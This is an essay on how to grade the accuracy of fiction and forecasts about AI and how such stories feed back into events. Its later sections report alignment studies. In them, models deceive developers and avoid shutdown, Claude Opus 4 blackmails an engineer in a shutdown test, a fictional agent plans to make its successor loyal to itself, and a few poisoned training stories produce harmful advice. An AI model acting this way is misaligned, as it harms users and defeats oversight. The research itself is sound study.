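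Someone looking for a match to the Titanic could also search every other sea story in print. The journalist W. T. Stead published a story in 1886 about a liner that sinks without enough lifeboats, and another in 1892 about a ship that hits an iceberg. Real ships hit icebergs, and shipping companies liked grand names. With enough stories and enough features to compare, a close match to some disaster was likely, though nobody could have said in advance which story would match which disaster.

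Robertson did include one detail that a reader in 1898 could have used, which is that the Titan carries as few lifeboats as the law allows. British rules at the time set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage, but the scale stopped at 10,000 tons, so the largest liners needed no more boats than a ship of that size. Anyone could have looked this up and worked out that many passengers would have no place in a boat. That was a good argument about a real danger, and it would have been equally good if Robertson had given the ship a different name and sunk her in a different month.

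Some matches between fiction and later events don't depend on hindsight. In 1944, American intelligence officers investigated the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* because Cleve Cartmill's story "Deadline" described an atomic bomb in detail, more than a year before the public learned of the Manhattan Project. But Cartmill had taken his physics from published articles, and anyone who read them could have made the same forecast. The match is therefore evidence that the physics was good rather than that fiction has special foresight.

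Writers sometimes reject credit for predictions. In Scientific American's *Science Fiction*, a writer whose story describes a secret centre that spreads false ideas online says he did not foresee social media or fake news, though he wrote it long before Facebook.

### Attempts to keep score

Systematic scores of how accurate the predictions in novels and films were are hard to find. The closest is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti. They assessed forecasts of military technology from five 1990s sources, including Ralph Peters's novel *The War in 2020* (1991), and judged them quite accurate overall. They found some of the technologies in the novel uncannily accurate, and suggested that this was because Peters was a US Army officer.

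One novel is weak evidence about novels in general. Kott and Perconti also did not score the novel's discussions of strategic issues, where Peters did worst. In his book the Soviet Union still exists in 2020, but it collapsed in the year he published it. The scoring therefore left out a discontinuous change of exactly the kind RAND has in mind.

A larger study scored predictions that science fiction writers made outside their fiction. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to do the scoring and reported the results in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous as entertainers rather than for being right. Arb searched about a third of their essays, interviews and other nonfiction for predictions, most of which concerned events at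 least 30 years away. Asimov and Clarke got roughly half right, and Heinlein got about 35% right.

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). These ratings are the closest thing to a test of RAND's claim, and Asimov did well, with only one wrong prediction in the strictest category. But the raters knew the results, and a wild guess looks more prescient once it has come true. After Karnofsky had drafted his post, the raters moved one prediction from difficulty 4 to 3, which he thought was a mistake. The category has so few predictions that one such change matters.

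The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in *Futurist predictions*. He assessed people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and all of them did badly. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% for accuracy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%. An article had credited Kurzweil with 86%, and Luu scored him using the list of predictions that it cited. The people Luu found more accurate mostly knew a subject in depth, but he picked them from memory, which he admits could have biased the comparison.

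A gap between 86% and 7% mostly reflects disagreement about what counts as a prediction coming true. Spicer found a milder disagreement in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, which used a language model to score predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles on Arb's scale. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had found. Scorers would probably disagree more about novels, because they would first have to decide whether the author was predicting anything.

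So RAND's claim is possible but unsupported. RAND also makes the more modest suggestion that fiction can help officials develop intuitions about breaks from trend. The stories don't have to come true for that, but the intuitions do have to be good, and anyone who gets them from fiction has to allow for what writers do to make a plot work.

### What a plot does to AI

A film about AI usually needs an actor to play the AI, so the AI gets a face, a voice and a grudge against humans. It also needs a contest that the heroes might win. In *The Terminator* (1984), the contest lasts for a whole film only because the AI plans badly. A computer network that has nearly wiped out humanity sends a single robot to kill a waitress, and she crushes it in a factory press.

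Fiction distorts the danger from AI in both directions. It shows more malice than there is reason to expect, because a villain who hates people is more interesting than a badly chosen training target. It also shows fights that are much more even than a real conflict with a far more capable system might be. Assuming that the truth is less frightening than fiction therefore corrects for the exaggerated malice but not for the understated gap in capability.

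In *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction: Between Narratives and Metaphors*, Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, argues that writers make AI human-like and autonomous because the drama requires it, regardless of what the technology can do, and that the robots are often metaphors for subjects such as slavery or class. She argues that taking them literally distracts readers from real risks such as surveillance and discrimination by companies and governments.

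She based her argument on interpreting selected works rather than counting them, and she wrote it before ChatGPT was released. Autonomy looks less like a dramatic invention now that AI agents can finish long software tasks by themselves. Writers still deserve little credit for depicting it, because they would probably have given AI a will of its own anyway.

For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues worked with critics and writers to choose 115 AI systems from science fiction. They rated each system on nine characteristics and used a statistical method to group similar ones. The four resulting groups were human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure that runs in the background. Fiction therefore depicts more than androids. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909),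 for instance, people depend on a vast automatic system that feeds and houses them, until it breaks down.

But Osawa's team chose AIs for diversity, so the size of each group doesn't show how often people meet that kind of AI in fiction. Measuring the bias would require a sample chosen by audience size or at random.

Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and colleagues examined 142 influential films about AI from 1920 to 2020 and found that about 8% of the 116 AI scientists in them were women. Women made up roughly a fifth of real AI professionals at the time of the study. A viewer who relied on the films would therefore have underestimated women's share of the field. Anyone could check that estimate against the real figure, but there is no such figure to check films' depictions of the future against.

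### Reading fiction for hopes and fears

Speculative fiction can be a good record of what people want and fear, even if its picture of the future is biased. Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and describes four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope that AI will give them much longer lives, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for freedom from work, but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then stop needing each other. They hope for power over their enemies, but fear that the machines will rise up.

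The neat pattern may reflect how people think about AI, how stories work, or both. A wish that comes true and ruins the person who made it is one of the oldest plots. Cave and Dihal could partly separate these explanations by asking people directly. With Kate Coughlan, they asked a representative sample of more than 1,000 people in Britain about the eight ideas. Only two, the hopes of an easier life and of a longer one, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots.

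Germany's defence ministry funded a bolder version of this, Project Cassandra, which looked for signs of coming violence in the literature of troubled regions. Jürgen Wertheimer, a professor of literature at Tübingen, led the project from about 2017 to 2020. His team focused less on plots than on what happened to the books, such as which ones governments banned and which won state prizes. Its best-known success was a warning about Azerbaijan and Armenia, which went to war in 2020.

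The reasoning is sensible, since a government preparing for war has a motive to promote hatred of the enemy, and novels are one place to look for it. But Azerbaijan and Armenia had been in conflict since 1988 and had fought as recently as 2016, so many people who hadn't studied the novels were worried too. To judge the method, we would need a full list of the places where the team did and didn't expect trouble.

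### Asking many people to write scenarios

Researchers can also collect stories by asking people to write them. For the study of generative AI and the news discussed earlier, Kieslich and colleagues recruited 52 news consumers, 52 technology developers and 52 content creators to write short scenarios, and analysed the answers of 119 of them. Recurring themes included worse journalism, lost jobs and political harm. The researchers also asked participants how to reduce the harms and what they thought of a rule in the draft EU AI Act that would make companies disclose their use of AI.

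Respondents who write stories can raise harms that the researchers hadn't thought of, which a questionnaire with a fixed list of risks doesn't allow. A story also has to connect the technology to somebody's life. Someone can tick "disinformation" on a form with nothing definite in mind, but a story about a grandmother sending her savings to a fake newsreader describes who gets hurt and how.

The three groups expected different harms, but the instructions may explain part of the difference. The researchers told each group what kind of main character to use, so news consumers wrote about news consumers and developers wrote about developers. A developer might have written a different story if she could have chosen a journalist as her main character. A later study could separate the effect of the writer's group from the effect of the character by randomly assigning characters within each group.

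Respondents also read a briefing on generative AI before they started that covered its problems with accuracy, attribution and bias. When those problems appear in the stories, they may reflect the briefing more than worries respondents already had. The researchers also had to discourage respondents from letting a chatbot write the story, since a chatbot's story would not be evidence of what the respondent feared.

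As with the government scenario sets, counting the stories that contain a harm doesn't show how likely the harm is.

### Testing behaviour in a simulated future

People are often poor judges of how they would behave with a technology they have never used. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose studying this behaviour by experiment. Researchers simulate a future technology, randomly assign participants to different versions of it, and measure what they do. Rahwan's centre in Berlin describes its aim with a remark it credits to Asimov, that a good science fiction story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". On this view, the experiments study how people will use a machine and leave the question of what it will do to engineers.

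The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 2*, the centre's own account of this work, lists a 2025 experiment on dishonesty by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues among its key references. Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine. The researchers varied how participants instructed the machine. One group wrote explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2". Another set a dial between accuracy and profit and left the rest to the machine.

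About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they wrote rules for the machine, and at most 16% when they used the dial. Dishonesty was probably so much more common with the dial because people could turn it towards profit and get a false report without asking for one. When the researchers tried language models as the delegates, the models carried out plainly dishonest instructions more often than human delegates did.

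A novelist who imagined all of this still couldn't have found out that the dial had a much larger effect than the rules. Participants were randomly assigned to the machines, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that the machine's design changed what people did. A company deciding how customers should instruct an AI agent could use the result.

Applying the result to the real world is harder. The stakes in the experiment were small, and the participants didn't know the researchers and would never meet the person they cheated. An accountant who lets an AI agent prepare false tax returns risks her licence. She will also have used such agents for years, and her profession may have rules for them by then. A half-hour experiment can't reproduce those habits and rules, which may largely determine how people use a technology.

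Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge serious threats to validity of this kind, and think these threats are one reason experimental scientists have avoided such work. They consider limiting the method to certain kinds of technology and making the simulations more immersive. In *Science Fiction Science*, his page about the project, Rahwan also wants researchers to report uncertainty better, so that policy debates don't rest on figures that look more precise than they are.

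His team's most famous project, the Moral Machine, shows why that matters. In this online game, launched in 2016, millions of people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. They made about 40 million choices between, for example, an old man and two children. So many answers make the averages very precise, but they measure what people click on when no one's life is at stake. Engineers also spend far more effort on avoiding such situations than on deciding who should die in them.

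A useful next step would be to check old experiments of this type against what happened later. In surveys from 2015, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in ones that would protect their passengers. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, so researchers could study whether this conflict has affected who uses these taxis, or whether price and waiting times have mattered more.

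### Fiction writers at the defence ministry

France has gone further than most countries in employing novelists. In 2019 its defence innovation agency announced the Red Team, a group of about ten science fiction writers and illustrators who would imagine threats to the country between 2030 and 2060. (A red team plays the enemy to find weaknesses.) The university PSL ran the programme with the agency, and scientists and military staff advised the writers. In one of their scenarios, people live inside personalised digital realities that filter out whatever they dislike, and the army has to evacuate a city whose residents can't agree on what is happening. In another, people driven from their homes by rising seas form a pirate nation.

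The ministry published only some of the scenarios, because a good account of how to attack France would also help an attacker. This secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from counting how many of the ideas were good. The stories are also set too far in the future to be scored as forecasts, though the programme's main purpose was to help the armed forces think of dangers they would otherwise have missed.

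The programme ended in 2023, and there doesn't seem to be a public evaluation of whether it did that. Officials praised it, but people who commission an unusual project and enjoy it are likely to praise it whether or not it changes any decisions. Press coverage was wide and mostly friendly, but this is only evidence that the stories interested journalists.

The ministry could have tested the programme cheaply by asking several groups of officers to list the weaknesses in a defence plan, after giving some groups the writers' scenarios and others an ordinary briefing of the same length. Specialists who didn't know which group had written which list could then have marked the weaknesses that were both real and new. If the groups given the scenarios had found more of these, that would have been good evidence for employing novelists, even if the events in the scenarios never happen.

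## How stories about AI change what happens

Suppose the French navy prepares for a pirate nation because of one of the Red Team's stories, and no pirate nation ever appears. The writers may have been wrong about the danger, or the navy's preparations may have deterred the pirates. Social scientists use "reflexivity" to mean the effect a published forecast or story has on the events it describes. It makes forecasts and stories hard to score for accuracy, because a warning can look like a false forecast when people heeded it, and a story can look like a good forecast because it inspired people to build what it describes.

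### Why the outcome can't grade a warning

Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody acts on her warning and a 10% chance if people do. People act, and the disaster doesn't happen. A critic who remembers only the 40% says she exaggerated, while an admirer says she saved everyone.

Her own numbers support neither of them. In 100 cases like this one, the disaster would happen 40 times without the warning and 10 times with it. If the preparations never cause a disaster, the warning prevents 30 disasters, and 60 cases would have had no disaster anyway. So when no disaster happens, even someone who fully trusts her should think there is only a one in three chance (30 out of 90) that the warning prevented one.

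Suppose a sceptic had given the disaster a 1% chance whatever anyone did. He gave a quiet outcome a 99% chance, and she gave it a 90% chance once people acted, so the likelihood ratio in his favour is only 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1. If everyone had ignored her, she would have given a quiet outcome a 60% chance, and the ratio would have been 0.99 ÷ 0.60 = 1.65. Because people heeded the warning, the quiet outcome is much weaker evidence about whether it was sound.

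Comparing places that acted on a warning with places that didn't can provide some evidence of whether the warning was right. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong, even in Italy and Russia, which had prepared much less. This suggests that some of the repairs were unnecessary. But the comparison is rough, because Russia relied less on computers and both countries could use software already fixed elsewhere. Even a rough comparison would be impossible for a superintelligence that affected every country at once.

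Forecasts can also help make themselves true. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies used the trend as a baseline for planning, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match the trend. The forecast therefore held for so long partly because the industry worked hard to meet it. But belief alone wasn't enough. Chipmakers also expected processors' clock speeds to keep climbing, and these levelled off in the mid-2000s because the chips ran too hot.

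RAND thinks AGI forecasts work in a similar way. Predicting that AGI will come soon attracts money and talent, which may bring it closer, and predicting that it is far off may slow it down. This is plausible, but RAND doesn't estimate the size of either effect. RAND also thinks shared dates can help safety researchers, investors and regulators coordinate.

### Officials and developers

People often say that a story influenced them. Showing that it did takes some reason to think that they would otherwise have acted differently.

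The film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, is one of the better cases of a story influencing policy. Ronald Reagan watched it in June 1983. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), he asked his top general whether this could really happen, and a week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months after the film, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. This is fairly good evidence of influence because Kaplan can trace the steps from Reagan's question to a review and then to the directive.

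The film's screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had been warning about such break-ins since 1967. Through the film, his warning reached Reagan, who hadn't read his paper. Because the idea came from an expert and Reagan's general checked it before anyone acted on it, the episode is not evidence that films are a good source of facts about computers.

A more recent case is weaker evidence that stories about AI change what happens. When Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. But the White House was already negotiating safety commitments with AI companies when the film came out that July,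 so Biden might well have signed the same order without seeing it.

Vice President Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He could easily have held this view before he read the scenario, so the interview doesn't show that it influenced him.

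Developers talk about fiction as well. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted the single word "her" when his company launched a talking assistant in May 2024, a reference to the 2013 film in which a man falls in love with one. But Apple had released Siri two years before the film, so the industry already had the idea for such a product. Altman also wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his life warning about AI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting people interested in it. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but the mechanism is plausible, because a warning that a technology could be immensely powerful can also attract people to it.

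Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he has a similar worry. AI companies might use *AI 2027* to raise money and go faster, or cite it to justify cutting corners on safety, arguing that China or a less careful company would otherwise win. He answered that the companies already want to do these things and would find another excuse, and that the public needs to know where AI is heading so that it can demand a change of course.

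At first sight, Kokotajlo needs the scenario to have little effect on companies and a large effect on everyone else. That is possible if company staff already believed most of it, and he says many of them did. Investors and officials are harder to account for, because they have power over the pace of AI, many of them were new to these ideas, and the same story could lead them to slow AI down or speed it up.

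### The Citrini story and the stock market

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a 7,000-word story dated June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. The next day the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell more than 1%, and IBM's shares fell 13%.

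The market commentator DePorre (2026) called the story the primary reason for the selling, and noted that its authors had clearly said it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that the dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

Citing CNBC, Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) reported that investors that day were also trying to work out the effect of President Trump's tariff changes, and it linked IBM's fall to new features in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A columnist at TheStreet Pro, who blamed AI fears himself, complained that the financial media had spent most of the day blaming tariffs.

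Investors had also been selling companies that looked vulnerable to AI for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February amid the same fears, and that the software company AppLovin lost almost a fifth of its value despite reporting higher profits than analysts had expected. Earlier that month, the AI executive Matt Shumer had published an essay telling office workers to be afraid, which Fortune reported had 85 million views. Falls of this size could therefore happen without Citrini.

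The timing doesn't show whether the story frightened investors. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, was surprised that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and even rose briefly. If the story had frightened investors on Sunday, prices should have dropped at the opening. But TheStreet Pro reported that the story circulated on Wall Street during Monday, so many traders may not have read it until the market was open.

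The best evidence that the story had an effect is which shares fell. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, reported that shares in many of the companies named in the story fell sharply, and someone worried only about tariffs has little reason to sell software companies in particular. But Citrini presumably named companies that already looked exposed to AI, and their shares would fall on any day when investors were nervous about AI. A better test would compare each named company with a similar one that Citrini left out, starting from the minute the story began to spread.

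Even a clear effect wouldn't show that investors believed the story. A trader who thinks it is silly should still sell if she expects others to take it seriously, because their selling will lower the price. A fall in February 2026 is also weak evidence about whether there will be a crisis in 2028.

### Training AI systems on text about AI

Stories about AI can also affect AI systems directly. Developers train language models on text that includes novels and research papers in which AIs deceive or attack people. When a developer then asks a model to act as an AI assistant, the model might reproduce the behaviour that this text attributes to AIs. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

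*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training four versions of a fairly small model from scratch. One version got ordinary internet text, and another got text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news reports, research papers and science fiction passages, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations in one version and behaving well in the other.

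The team then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They based some of the situations on *AI 2027*, in which a system called Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In one question, they asked the model whether it would do the same.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, situations that the invented documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
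|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples had a small effect in the situations they covered and none in the others. A model that answered at random would score about 50%, so 51% doesn't show a preference for misbehaving. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered. Filtering also helped, but the filter removed neutral discussion of AI along with frightening stories, so removing the stories may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

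After the team trained the models to be helpful assistants, the version trained on extra examples of misbehaving AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary version. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has seen many examples of it. However, some versions that got the bad examples only late in their initial training stayed worse after the assistant training. The version trained on examples of well-behaved AIs kept a large advantage. When both were told to be helpful, harmless and honest, it made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary version.

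In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that a company plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about the engineer responsible. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic said it believed the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

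Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a more careful, technical account in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, and that it fell back on those expectations because Anthropic's safety training had consisted mostly of chats and hardly covered AIs acting on their own. One clue is that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of the safety training depended on the name.

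To change these expectations, the team trained models on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although few of the stories related to blackmail. In another experiment, models that had started with the constitution documents kept their advantage through later training by trial and reward.

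These results show that good stories help, but they don't show that bad stories caused the problem, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. Testing Anthropic's explanation directly would require training a model without the science fiction and seeing whether it still blackmails people. The team also got excellent results without stories, by training Claude on conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas.

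According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's public summary of the work, no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has blackmailed anyone in this test. The result is weak evidence of good character in Haiku 4.5 itself, because Anthropic had trained it on very similar situations. Anthropic accepts that its tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

Stories can change how an AI behaves without mentioning AI. In an experiment from *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people helping each other. In 100 of them, the helper responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user. The 100 stories would probably have had much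 less effect among the billions of documents in GPT-4.1's original training data.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Sun asked Kokotajlo whether AI systems might learn to take over from reading *AI 2027*. He answered that a company whose AI would take over because of stories in its training data is building AI the wrong way, and that something else would probably go wrong even without the stories. He compared it to finding raccoons in the machinery of a Moon rocket. The engineers should take the raccoons out, he said, but nobody should get on the rocket afterwards.

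Later experiments mostly support him. Tice's model still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time after training on data with nearly all discussion of AI removed. The harmful advice in *Story Imprinting* came from stories about humans, so deleting every story about AI would not have removed its source.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training a model on good stories can't ensure that it is safe. The researchers trained models on documents about an invented charter for trading ships, which sometimes requires choosing a more expensive ship. They then gave one model 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, yet the model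 still endorsed the charter when asked about it. The documents described trading rules, so the percentages may differ for stories about AI, but the effect of bad stories might be just as easy to override.

I think Kokotajlo's reply falls short because companies may launch the rocket anyway. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of disastrous failure without frightening stories in its training data and a 12% chance with them. Nobody should trust it in either case, as he says, but the stories still add two percentage points. His argument shows that removing them isn't enough, but not that they are harmless.

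Any one author probably contributes very little to that harm. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of invented documents to the main stage of training. A story of 50,000 tokens would have to appear 100,000 times to match that, and even at that scale the measured effect of bad examples was small. Developers can also easily leave a famous scenario out of the training data, and Kokotajlo agrees that they should. If they leave *AI 2027* in and a future model tries to make its successor loyal to itself, people grading the forecast won't know whether the *AI 2027* team predicted this behaviour or helped to teach it.

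### Keeping a forecast gradable

An author can sometimes avoid these problems by separating the forecast from the response to it. The forecaster with the disaster warning shows why a single number isn't enough. Suppose the government acts only if she publishes a probability of 30% or more, and acting lowers the true chance of disaster from 40% to 10%. Any number she publishes will be wrong, because the true chance is 10% if she publishes 30% or more and 40% if she publishes anything lower.

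A less abrupt government would give her a way out. If the chance that it acts is equal to the probability p that she publishes, the number that remains true after publication is:

p = 0.10p + 0.40(1 − p), so p ≈ 0.31

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani worked out the general conditions under which a published numerical forecast can still prove correct after people react to it. To find such a number, however, a forecaster has to know exactly how the government will react to it.

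It is much easier for a forecaster to publish both probabilities of disaster, 40% if the government doesn't act and 10% if it does. These stay the same however many people read them, as long as publishing affects the risk only through the government's action. If the government acts, graders score only the 10%. If the forecaster makes many such forecasts, graders can check whether about a tenth of the heeded warnings still ended in disaster.

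A forecast of what will happen if the government doesn't act can't be tested if the government does act. A forecaster who is confident that it will act can therefore claim a 90% chance of disaster without action and not expect her score to suffer. Readers need some other reason to believe that estimate, such as an argument they can check or her record in cases where nobody acted on her warnings.

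The condition also has to be precise. *AI 2040* predicted that, without decisive government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. If Congress passes a modest safety law and superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2030, the forecast's authors could say the law was decisive, while critics could say it changed nothing. Naming a threshold in advance, such as a legal cap on the computing power used to train one model, would prevent most of that argument.

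Authors can also predict things that the response to their warning is unlikely to change. Someone who warns that spies will steal a leading AI model could forecast both the theft and the number of attempted break-ins. Better security might stop every theft, but many of the attempts would still happen, and a company could count them. If it found almost none over several years, better security would probably not explain why the forecast was wrong.

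The surest way to keep a forecast from influencing the events it predicts is to seal it until its dates have passed, so that nobody can read it and act on it. A forecaster can build an honest record this way, but she can't use the sealed forecast to warn anyone.
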